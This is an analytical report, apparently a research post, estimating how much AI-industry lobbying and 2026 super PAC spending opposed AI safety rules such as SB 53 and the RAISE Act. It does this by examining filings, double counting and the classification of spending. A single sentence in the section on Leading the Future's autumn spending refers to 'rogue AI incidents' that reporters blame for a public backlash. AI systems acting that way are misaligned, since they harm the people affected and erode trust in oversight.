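Axiom's report allows a slightly better estimate of Meta's lobbying spending on SB 1047. Meta's total includes Axiom's $48,000 fee, and subtracting it leaves $318,000. Dividing that equally among the bills gives SB 1047 about $10,300. Axiom named only seven bills, so an equal share of its fee adds about $6,900, for a total of roughly $17,000.

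Neither calculation allows for the bill's importance. SB 1047 attracted "a massive amount of media and lobbying attention", according to MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, and Meta surely cared more about it than about most of the others. If it took five times as much effort as each other item, its share would be 5/35 of the total, or about $52,000. If it took ten times as much, its share would be 10/40, or about $92,000. These weights are guesses, and nothing in the filings shows which is closer. A responsible estimate for the quarter would be $12,000 to $92,000. The evidence that this money was spent opposing the bill is Meta's letter to lawmakers.

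An equal split can also greatly overstate spending on an AI bill. Google reported $10.7 million in the same quarter, its largest ever in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). Most of that went to two groups that ran advertisements against bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. If Google's list of bills were as long as Meta's, an equal split would assign about $345,000 to SB 1047, even though most of that money paid for advertising about the journalism bills. CalMatters' 2026 article describes Google's 2024 spending as an effort to defeat both AI regulation and a journalism bill, which a reader could mistake for a campaign solely against AI rules. Analysts should subtract itemised payments from the total before dividing the rest.

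### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 was before the legislature or the governor from January to September 2025. The company figures are annual, so they cannot show a rise and fall within that year.

| California lobbying | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | at least $4.6 million |
| Google | at least $10.7 million | over $3.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | $300,000 |
| Anthropic | none reported | over $200,000 |
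| OpenAI | nearly $140,000 | over $155,000 |

The 2025 figures and OpenAI's 2024 figure come from CalMatters. CalMatters puts Google's 2024 spending at $10 million, but Google spent more than that in the third quarter alone, so the table uses the third-quarter figure as a minimum.

Meta's total, which excludes its much larger donations to state election committees, was its highest since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. Legislators were considering more than 50 AI bills that session. If Meta had divided its lobbying money equally among 50 of them and lobbied on nothing else, it would have spent $92,000 on SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz also set a record, but the firm has large cryptocurrency investments, and CalMatters treats its spending as part of that industry's push.

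OpenAI's figures give the clearest comparison between the two bills. It opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it urged Newsom to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead of new state rules. Yet its annual spending on California lobbying hardly grew. It began lobbying there in the spring of 2024 and spent roughly $47,000 a quarter that year, then $39,000 a quarter in 2025. Its federal lobbying spending rose by 70 per cent over the same two years.

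California's statewide lobbying totals are of little use for tracking AI companies' spending. Capitol Weekly (2025) found that payments to lobbying firms were just over $90 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $91 million in the third, when SB 53 passed. AI companies account for so little of this that the total would barely change even if they doubled their spending.

In New York, the best-documented opponent of the RAISE Act is the American Innovators Network, a coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state in 2025. From the start of June, it also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the act and other New York bills. Adding the two sums could count some money twice, because one of the contracts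 covers social media campaigning. Contract values are also what a client agreed to pay over a whole year, so they can't be used to tell whether spending peaked while the bill was pending.

The campaign continued after the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 19 December. A count that ended at the final vote would miss half a year of lobbying aimed at her.

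### Why there is no reliable national total

Lobbying reports in California and New York, which passed the laws on catastrophic risk, don't show whether a client supported or opposed a bill, but reports in some other states do. Colorado's lobbyists report whether a client is supporting, opposing, amending or only monitoring a bill, and Montana and Nebraska also require lobbyists to report positions, according to Reinvent Albany's *Testimony to Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government* (2024). Wisconsin makes reporting them optional. Colorado passed a broad consumer protection law on AI in 2024, so its records could show who opposed that law.

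A national total built from state reports would combine spending for and against legislation. Reinvent Albany's *Requires lobbyists to report support for or opposition to legislation* (2026) makes this complaint about the $377 million spent on lobbying in New York in 2024. The total would also mix figures with different coverage, since California's company reports include advertising and in-house staff, while Capitol Weekly's figures cover only lobbying firms. It would omit activity below a state's reporting threshold.

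Adding state and federal totals would also count some money twice, because companies that use Method C, such as Nvidia, include state lobbying in their federal figures. Anthropic's federal figures exclude state lobbying, so adding its two totals does not double-count.

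## AI super PACs, from the 2025 launches to the 2026 results

Election filings are easier to interpret than lobbying reports because a super PAC has to name the candidate each advertisement supports or opposes. The sums are also larger. AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle, according to Stan, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported about $18 million of federal lobbying between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026. However, published totals for the largest network, Leading the Future, range from $37 million to more than $140 million. Most of these figures are defensible, but they count money at different stages, from donors' pledges to spending on advertisements.

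### From a promise to an advertisement

Leading the Future is the name of both the network and its lead committee, which collects nearly all the money and passes it to affiliates that buy advertisements. Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that one of them praised a candidate for fighting the MAGA movement and the other promoted a "MAGA warrior". The fourth super PAC, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres and began advertising only in mid-October 2026.

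The "MAGA warrior" was Chris Gober, a Republican running for an open House seat in Texas. The money behind his advertisements started as pledges, which do not appear in filings. The pledges became reportable contributions on 22 August 2025, a week after the lead committee registered, when the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in White's tracker of technology money in politics.

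Super PACs report their receipts, payments and cash on Form 3X. In a year without a federal election, committees on the usual schedule file at the end of July and the end of the following January. Leading the Future registered in August, so its first report was not due until 31 January 2026, and for five months the public had only the network's own statements about its finances.

Before the end of 2025, the lead committee sent $5 million to American Mission. Both committees report such a transfer, one as a payment and the other as a receipt, so adding up every committee's receipts counts the money twice. American Mission then paid Summit Ridge Media Group to produce and place advertisements. Spending on an advertisement that urges people to vote for Gober is an independent expenditure, which a super PAC generally has to report within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before an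 election. Most tallies of AI election spending rely on these 24- and 48-hour reports.

Spending figures can cover different things even at this last stage. The Texas Tribune reports that American Mission had spent about $747,000 on Gober by late February 2026. It also cites the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, which put the cost of airing one of the ads at $372,000. The smaller figure covers only airtime and is probably part of the larger one.

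### Why the published totals differ

| Total for Leading the Future | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| more than $100 million | August 2025 | Money announced at the launch, including pledges |
| $50.3 million | End of 2025 | Receipts in the lead committee's own filing |
| $125 million | End of 2025 | The network's statement of what all its groups had raised |
| more than $140 million | April 2026 | A later statement by the network |
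| about $76 million | June 2026 | Outside donations to all the network's super PACs |
| $37.3 million | Late November 2026 | Independent expenditures |

*AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported at the launch that the group had raised $100 million. The lead committee had received half of that by the end of the year.

In one article, the news outlet NOTUS reported that the network said its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but that the lead committee's filing listed $50.3 million. Outside donors gave the affiliates only another $750,000. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software firm Palantir, gave the rest to American Mission. The filings therefore account for about $51 million, leaving $74 million unexplained.

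Some of the missing money was probably in the network's nonprofits. The network claimed $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, when its super PACs held about $50 million. Most of the rest looks like pledges. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026 and that Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation. If the network counted both sums in advance, they would explain $50 million of the missing money, and the $20 million in cash outside the super PACs would explain most of what remains.

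The network's next announcement supports this reading. By April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That was only about $15 million more than its claim at the end of 2025, but the lead committee alone received $25 million in the first quarter, so the earlier total almost certainly included some of that money.

Campaign Legal Center (2026) reaches a similar total for a different reason. Its complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $25 million from Brockman and his wife, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity, for a total of $125.1 million. But the lead committee has received only $75.1 million, which is the sum without the firm's $50 million, so Campaign Legal Center appears to have counted the two founders' gifts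 twice. If Campaign Legal Center used the same list for its September total of over $180 million in AI industry donations, that total is also about $50 million too high.

The best figure for disclosed receipts is $75.9 million, made up of the lead committee's $75.1 million and the affiliates' $750,000. Citation Needed gives $80.8 million because it counts a $5 million transfer to Think Big as new money. The lead committee reported no donations in the third quarter of 2026.

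By late November the network had made $37.3 million in independent expenditures, and Stan puts its remaining cash at just over $20 million. The other $18 million or so that it received must have gone to things that independent expenditure reports do not cover, such as staff, consultants, state committees and the nonprofit Build American AI. Counting only independent expenditures therefore misses about a third of the network's spending, and some of that third could well have paid for campaigns against safety rules.

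### What nonprofits and vendors leave undisclosed

Build American AI can run advertisements that name a candidate and praise or attack that person's record on AI. As long as the advertisements avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the main document the group must file is an annual tax return stating the total it raised, according to NOTUS. The group's total for 2026 will not appear until 2027 at the earliest, too late to use in estimating opposition during the campaign.

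The super PACs disclose more, but the Campaign Legal Center argues that they still conceal whom they pay. When the Center filed its complaint on 5 May 2026, about 94 per cent of American Mission's payments had gone to Summit Ridge, and about 97 per cent of Think Big's had gone to another company, Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. The only other client the Center found for Summit Ridge was a Florida committee in the same network.

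A super PAC has to name the vendors it pays but can usually leave out a vendor's subcontractors. The Campaign Legal Center argues that this exception does not apply here because the two companies are extensions of the super PACs, not independent businesses. On that view, the super PACs broke the law by not naming the firms that made and placed the advertisements.

The payments totaled over $10.5 million at the time of the complaint. By late October, American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The FEC currently lacks the quorum it needs to act on the complaint.

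The outcome of the complaint would make little difference to a measure of opposition. Most of the $38.7 million paid for independent expenditures that the super PACs reported separately, so adding it to their advertising totals would count that money twice. The public can still see which candidates the advertisements supported, but not how much was spent on air time and how much on consultants' fees, which would help in judging how much of the spending reached voters.

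### The Public First network and its allies

Public First also has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. A third, also called Public First, works with both parties. Unlike Build American AI, Public First's nonprofit has paid for a large part of the network's election work.

By the spring of 2026, the nonprofit Public First Action had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it did not name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Its only publicly known donor is Anthropic, whose gift cannot be used for federal election work. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million more to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports. In total, about $15 million spent in favour of stronger safeguards has no named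 source. Leading the Future's super PACs, by contrast, get nearly all their money from named donors.

Public First's bipartisan super PAC disclosed more of its funding. It raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, including $1 million from Amodei, and sent nearly all of it to Jobs and Democracy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the network's super PACs, told Transformer that Leading the Future's spending was a particular reason for the gift. At the end of June, the network's three super PACs together held about $2.1 million, while Leading the Future's lead committee held $31.5 million.

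More groups on Public First's side joined in as the election approached. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, announced $1.65 million in new donations in October and had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, another new safety group, announced $4 million in spending. Hashim and Irwin report these figures and also that Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Because that money went to a separate committee, a tally of Public First's own advertising would leave it out.

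### Money in state elections

Federal filings do not cover races for governor or state legislature, where Meta is the biggest AI spender. Meta reportedly has $65 million for state committees, including a California super PAC that Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* names alongside Leading the Future. The $65 million seems to be set aside for elections, so it is more comparable to the $100 million Leading the Future had at launch than to what that network spent on advertising.

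The Texas Tribune found that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, including races for the legislature. Meta owns data centre campuses in the state, and the leaders of both chambers want to address data centres' effect on the water supply in 2027. Meta may therefore have been more concerned with water policy than with policy on catastrophic AI risk.

In state politics, Leading the Future funds a Florida committee that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a new group linked to the AI industry bought many advertisements during the state's Democratic primary for attorney general. Transformer expected Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that promotes the Trump administration's approach to AI, to launch a super PAC. The $79 million spent on federal races doesn't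 include spending like this, so it is a minimum for all AI election spending.

### Spending and results in 2026

The two main networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, according to Sledge, about two-fifths of it on the New York race that Bores lost. Leading the Future then spent roughly $10 million on the general election. By 5 November, all AI super PACs together had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan.

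The $79 million greatly overstates opposition to safety rules. Leading the Future accounts for $37.3 million of it, less than half, and Public First's super PACs, which support stronger safeguards, account for much of the rest. White's $250 million figure for crypto and AI together is an even worse measure, because crypto groups spent $170 million of it.

Leading the Future spent its $37.3 million across 50 races. Citation Needed counts $18.8 million in support of Republicans, $10.3 million in support of Democrats and $8.2 million against Democrats. Nearly all the spending against Democrats targeted Bores. No other candidate except Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, accounted for more than $1.4 million. Most of the network's money supported friendly candidates rather than attacking critics, although supporting one candidate can also be a way to defeat another.

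Graham's campaign was the network's biggest investment in the general election. By early November, American Mission and Building the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting her, a figure that later filings raised to $5.2 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Even with that nickname, a Republican ally of the AI industry could easily have lost without any backlash against AI, because Republicans did badly almost everywhere. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) compares outside groups by the share of their general-election money that backed winners. That share was 44 per cent across all groups, but only 3 per cent for the main Republican Senate super PAC and 4 per cent for its House counterpart.

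Two estimates of how much money went to close races differ sharply but can both be right. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI money went to competitive races. Sledge included primary spending in the total, which makes the share spent on close general elections look small. White's figure mainly reflects the crypto industry, which spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio.

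Sledge's 5 per cent is also out of date, because the analysis ended about a week before the election. By late November, Graham's race alone made up 14 per cent of Leading the Future's independent expenditures, which is still a small share but nearly three times Sledge's figure.

Stan's estimate that Leading the Future had just over $20 million in cash left predates the post-election reports, which super PACs had to file by 3 December. Those reports cover 15 October to 23 November, when a super PAC can spend nearly all its money. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), for example, shows the pro-Trump super PAC's cash falling from $164 million to $3.5 million. Leading the Future probably did not spend nearly as much of its cash. Bot Mutiny notes that its last report before late October showed $34 million, and it made about $9 million in independent expenditures after mid-October. That would leave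 $25 million, fairly close to Stan's estimate.

### Why Leading the Future held back in the autumn

Leading the Future spent very little over the summer. It had spent $23.5 million by 22 June, the day before the New York primary, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Hashim and Irwin put the total at $28.4 million by mid-October, with nearly all of the increase coming in the final month. Spending then picked up again, so the network never withdrew completely. It is unclear why it spent so little on the general election when it had tens of millions of dollars available.

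The network has not explained its decisions, so the explanations come from rivals and outside observers. Sledge attributes the caution to public anger about data centres and job losses. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In a Data for Progress poll described by Bot Mutiny, about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. However, Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and voters often don't know who paid for an advertisement.

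Candidates also faced organised pressure. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 groups that asks politicians to reject Leading the Future's support. A candidate in a close race might reasonably have decided that the super PAC's advertisements were not worth the criticism.

But hostility to AI did not necessarily decide votes. In June, Fortune (2026) cited a Blue Rose Research survey that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, although it had gained importance faster than any other issue. The survey came before most of the rogue AI incidents that Hashim and Irwin blame for the later backlash, so AI may well have mattered more by November. Still, fear of the data centre issue can't fully explain the network's behaviour. In October the network began advertising through a super PAC created to support candidates who favour data centres, and its largest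 general-election investment went to one of them.

Another possibility is that the network preferred likely winners all along. White says crypto super PACs spend small amounts on candidates who are already sure to win, which rewards their allies and improves the groups' record. Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, the crypto network that made this approach famous, and the Leading the Future network's spending in Texas fits this pattern. American Mission stayed out of the first round of a Republican primary in Lubbock, then spent about $579,000 on Tom Sell after he won more than double the vote of any rival. Brian Roberts, a political scientist, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy is "to elect kindred spirits."

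The primary usually decides who wins a safe seat, so a network that wants reliable allies in Congress would spend most of its money in the spring and have little reason to spend heavily in November. This explains why so little went to contested general-election races, without assuming that the network changed its plan. It also explains a $200,000 expenditure supporting Nathaniel Moran that puzzled Hashim and Irwin. Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, held views on AI that were a poor fit, but the network may have wanted a good relationship with a member who was likely to win.

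Leading the Future may also be saving money for later. Hashim expects it to regroup with a more partisan plan for 2028, and $20 million would be a useful start. Super PACs can keep money from one election to the next, so low spending in 2026 doesn't mean the opposition has gone away.

Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew the $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI employees, and that Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted giving anything at all. Together with the lack of donations in the third quarter, this is the best evidence of a real retreat. Hostility to AI probably hurt the network more through its donors and their employees than through voters. Neither saving money nor a preference for safe seats explains why the donations stopped, though the preference for safe seats better explains where the network spent the money it still had.

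In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. He was giving up on the method, but not necessarily on the policies it was meant to win.

The Project On Government Oversight's total for federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose by 23 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while Leading the Future's lead committee received no donations in the third quarter. The lobbying total probably counts some outside firms' fees twice, and Anthropic's share includes lobbying for safety rules, so the industry's opposition to such rules may have grown by less than 23 per cent. Still, an analyst who looked only at super PAC donations would conclude that this opposition had collapsed, when the lobbying reports suggest that it was still growing.

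## Which spending opposes safety rules

To estimate how much of the gross spending opposes safety rules, an analyst first subtracts the money spent in favour of binding safety rules, then estimates how much of the rest concerns such rules at all. Chip export controls, child safety laws and data centre permits do not count as safety rules here. Some supporters of AI safety care about export controls, and counting those controls as safety rules would completely change the result for Nvidia.

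### Removing the money spent for safety rules

Published totals often combine spending for and against safety rules. Sledge's total of $50.7 million for the 2026 primaries includes both Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future spent $37.3 million on the whole election, about $10 million of it after the primaries, so it spent roughly $27 million of the $50.7 million, and Public First spent nearly half.

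The error can be larger in a single race. The two networks spent $21.3 million on Alex Bores's primary in New York. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at about $8 million, which leaves about $13 million spent supporting him. Counting the whole sum as opposition would give a figure more than two and a half times the actual amount.

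Fundraising and lobbying totals also include money from supporters of safety rules. The two networks told CNBC they had raised more than $200 million by the summer of 2026, but Public First Action raised $80 million of that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported $8.3 million of federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic accounted for 43 per cent of it.

An analyst should exclude supporters' spending from the opposition total without also subtracting it. In Bores's race, opponents spent $8 million and supporters spent $13 million, so the opposition figure is $8 million. The supporters' money may have made the opposition's spending less effective, but that doesn't change how much opponents spent.

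### Anthropic's positions and gifts

Total AI industry spending can't be used to measure opposition to safety rules, mainly because it includes Anthropic's spending in support of them. When Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, it said it wanted transparency from the most advanced developers, export controls on chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks (Anthropic, 2026). It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

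When it announced another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) argued that transparency was no longer enough. It called for laws requiring developers, including Anthropic, to test models that pose a catastrophic risk, submit them to independent evaluation and keep them secure. It also argued that governments should be able to fine companies that break the rules, and ultimately to slow or block the release of a dangerous model.

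Critics say Anthropic wants rules that would burden its rivals. Testing and security cost money, and a company that already does both would have less to change. Anthropic replies that regulation would bring it more scrutiny, and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. This limit is a fair answer to concerns about startups, but a weaker one to concerns about OpenAI, Google and Meta, which are Anthropic's real competitors. Tighter export controls would also hold back its Chinese rivals.

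A donor's motive makes little difference to how the spending is classified, because money spent to pass a testing law supports that law even if the donor is acting out of self-interest. Motive would matter if Anthropic were backing a weak law to head off a stronger one. The July statement shows little sign of that, since its proposals go further than the state transparency laws Anthropic had already supported.

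The $40 million does not belong in a tally of election spending either. Anthropic barred the use of the first gift in federal elections, and its July statement extends the bar to state and local candidates and applies it to both gifts. When the first gift became public, most of the press assumed it would go to candidates, and Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the bar only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the federal law against political contributions by government contractors.

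The money can still help candidates indirectly. A nonprofit must usually keep election work to less than half of its spending, so each dollar of public education that Anthropic pays for leaves room for nearly a dollar of election work funded by other donors. By late October the nonprofit had given its three super PACs $24.3 million, according to filings that Koltai examined. Public education can also closely resemble campaigning. In one advertisement, the nonprofit said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to phone him about AI safeguards, without telling anyone how to vote.

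Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it voluntarily, up to $5,000 each a year, and that it will support both parties. Without a record of whom it backs and why, its donations are best not counted as either support for safety rules or opposition to them.

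### What four companies lobby on

Most of the subjects in Anthropic's lobbying reports have little to do with safety rules, and the same is true of the other companies' reports. Excluding Anthropic's lobbying from the opposition total therefore does not mean that all of it supports those rules.

The table sorts the subjects in four federal lobbying reports. Each bill or topic counts once, even if it appears under several issue codes. Meta's row covers only bills, because its report runs other topics together in long lists. The text of Meta's report comes from Quiver Quantitative (2026), a data company that republishes filings.

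| Report | Safety rule | Ambiguous | Other business |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Q4 2025 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| Nvidia, Q1 2026 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Meta, Q1 2026 (bills only) | 1 | 2 | 37 |

OpenAI's lobbying report discloses $890,000 in spending and lists five topics but no bills. Copyright, privacy, and cloud computing and infrastructure are ordinary business concerns. Cybersecurity could mean protecting models from theft or selling software to the government, and "artificial intelligence" could cover any AI policy.

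Anthropic gives much more detail. Judging only by their titles, two of its 25 items look like safety rules, "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" and the AI National Security Safeguards Act. Seven more are ambiguous. They include AI legislation and standards in general, two bills on military AI, and the annual defence and intelligence bills, which can carry almost any provision. Of the other 16, six concern export controls or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), four concern jobs and the economy, and two concern children. The last four are energy, health care, the federal budget and procurement, where Anthropic also mentions its acceptable use policy.

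Nvidia lobbies mostly about selling chips. It names three bills on chip security, exports and remote access, along with the annual defence bill. Under its other four issue codes, which include energy, competition policy and research, it states that no specific legislation was pending. The company's best-known victory was over the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reports that lawmakers left the act out of that year's defence bill. The act would not have required anybody to make a model safer, though a journalist could reasonably call its exclusion a defeat for AI regulation.

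Anthropic and Nvidia both list the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act in their lobbying disclosures. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, while Nvidia opposes limits on its sales, so a spending total based on a search for either bill would combine money from both sides.

Most of the 40 bills Meta lists are about children online, app stores, privacy or fraud. One of the others is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which counts as a safety rule because SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. The RISE and SANDBOX Acts deal with AI companies' legal obligations more broadly, so it is unclear whether they count as safety rules.

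Other companies lobby on equally varied issues. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft lobbied on education, tax, digital trade and software patents, according to Axios. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 that quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier, as its members rushed to build data centers. By the third quarter, Gold reports, the AI labs were lobbying on antitrust. All of this counts toward the growth in AI lobbying, but none of it is opposition to safety rules.

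Neither preemption nor model testing appears by name in any of the four lists, although preemption has been one of the industry's main demands in Washington since 2025. Lobbyists may have reported it under a general entry such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" or under the defence bill. Counting only bill titles would probably understate the share of lobbying that concerns safety rules.

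### Why the number of items is a poor guide to dollars

Two safety items out of 25 do not show that 8 per cent of Anthropic's spending went to safety. As with Meta's California spending, an even split does not account for how much work each item took. The website Congress.wiki uses a similar method, dividing each filing's amount evenly among the issues in it.

The answer also depends on how the spending is divided, even when the lobbying is the same. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026. Splitting that evenly among its 25 items gives $79,000 to health care and $158,000 to the two safety items. But health care also has an issue page to itself, so splitting the money evenly among the seven pages, and then among the items on each page, raises the health care amount to $304,000 and lowers the safety amount to $76,000.

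Changes in what a company lists are no more reliable as a guide to changes in its spending. Anthropic listed 16 distinct items in the first quarter of 2026 and 25 in the second. Including repeats on different pages, its entries rose from 43 to 76 (77 per cent), while its spending rose by 26 per cent. OpenAI's spending grew by 35 per cent between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but its list of topics hardly changed, according to Axios.

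The counts still help rule out some estimates. It is unlikely that as much as half of Meta's federal lobbying concerned safety rules, since nearly all the bills it named were about something else. OpenAI's entries are so vague that almost any share is possible.

### Preemption

Preemption is the hardest aim to classify. It could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to want it, since one national rulebook is cheaper to follow than 50. According to Stan, the industry argues that separate state regimes would slow development and give China an advantage.

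The two super PAC networks don't divide neatly over preemption either. Brad Carson, who leads the nonprofit Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress adopted a comprehensive federal approach. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's first advertisement supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act.

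The TRUMP America AI Act would write into law the national framework that the president called for in his executive order against state AI laws. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that the group opposes state laws and pointed out that it supported the final RAISE Act.

That support is equally consistent with wanting weaker rules and wanting uniform ones. Leading the Future attacked Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the act. It began supporting the law after Governor Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, but those changes also brought New York's law closer to California's.

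A better test is what would replace the state laws. Overriding them without a replacement would remove safety rules, so money spent on that outcome opposes those rules, whatever the spender's motive. A stricter federal law would strengthen them. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, told CNBC that members of both parties dislike "preempting with nothing", but Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said that overriding state laws would be the foundation of any bill.

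The test matters most for Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit. Gizmodo describes the group's $10 million campaign for "a uniform national approach to AI", which would probably override the stricter state proposals. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) also describes a push for federal rather than state regulation. Most of this money should count as opposition to safety rules unless an equally strong federal rule replaced the state safety laws. Some of it should not, because the campaign would also override state laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Safety advocacy may not have caused the spending, since a company that wanted a single set of rules for commercial reasons might have paid for the campaign anyway.

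### What election advertisements are about

Super PAC advertisements give even less direct evidence of purpose than lobbying reports. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mention AI. Both networks run such advertisements. In Texas, Public First's super PACs supported Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, with advertisements that left out AI and portrayed Trump differently depending on the audience.

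The advertisements' silence on AI is part of the strategy. *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, a blog post by danieleth, explains that they concentrate on subjects voters care about, such as health care or inflation. Voters don't need to know what the super PAC wants, as long as politicians do. An analyst who sorted the advertisements by topic would therefore wrongly conclude that almost none of the money concerned AI.

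The nonprofits' advertisements discuss AI more openly, as the one about Gottheimer shows, but their cost is harder to find. The Tech Oversight Project's *Elections 2026* (2026) is a library of super PAC and nonprofit advertisements compiled by critics of the industry. It is useful for checking what a group has told voters, though its compilers say they cannot catalogue every digital advertisement.

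The choice of candidates is better evidence of opposition to safety rules. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most AI-linked spending in Texas supported candidates who had indicated they wanted fewer regulations on the industry. Leading the Future's attack on Bores is even clearer evidence, because the group targeted him for his record on AI safety legislation.

At its launch, Leading the Future promised to oppose politicians who it thought were holding back the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes the group's leaders describing a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and they presented their network as the counterforce. These statements show opposition to regulation in general, and safety rules are only part of that.

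Candidate questionnaires help show which policies a group's money supports. Public First Action asks candidates about transparency, whistleblowers and national security risks, but also about children and jobs, so even its money is not all for safety rules. Build American AI has its own questionnaire, which Transformer compares to a crypto group's scoring of candidates. Axios reports that Innovation Council Action plans to score lawmakers on their support for the president's whole AI agenda, which could cover much more than safety rules. The group announced a budget of $100 million, but Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found a defunct PAC and a little-watched video, so that sum should be left out of any total until there is evidence that the group has spent it.

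### Estimating the safety share

Leading the Future spent about $8 million of its $37.3 million in independent expenditures, or 21 per cent, on attacking Bores, and nearly all of that concerned safety rules. Another $5.2 million, or 14 per cent, supported Darline Graham, whose race was closely tied to data centres. The blogger danieleth predicted in 2025 that the network would end up in fights over data centres and energy, which safety advocates would mostly stay out of.

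The remaining 65 per cent mainly supported candidates friendly to the industry, who will vote on every issue it cares about. If only a quarter of that money was meant to influence safety rules, including preemption, the network's safety share is a little under 40 per cent. If all of it was, the share is about 86 per cent. Rounding the range to 40 to 85 per cent gives $15 million to $32 million of election spending against safety rules.

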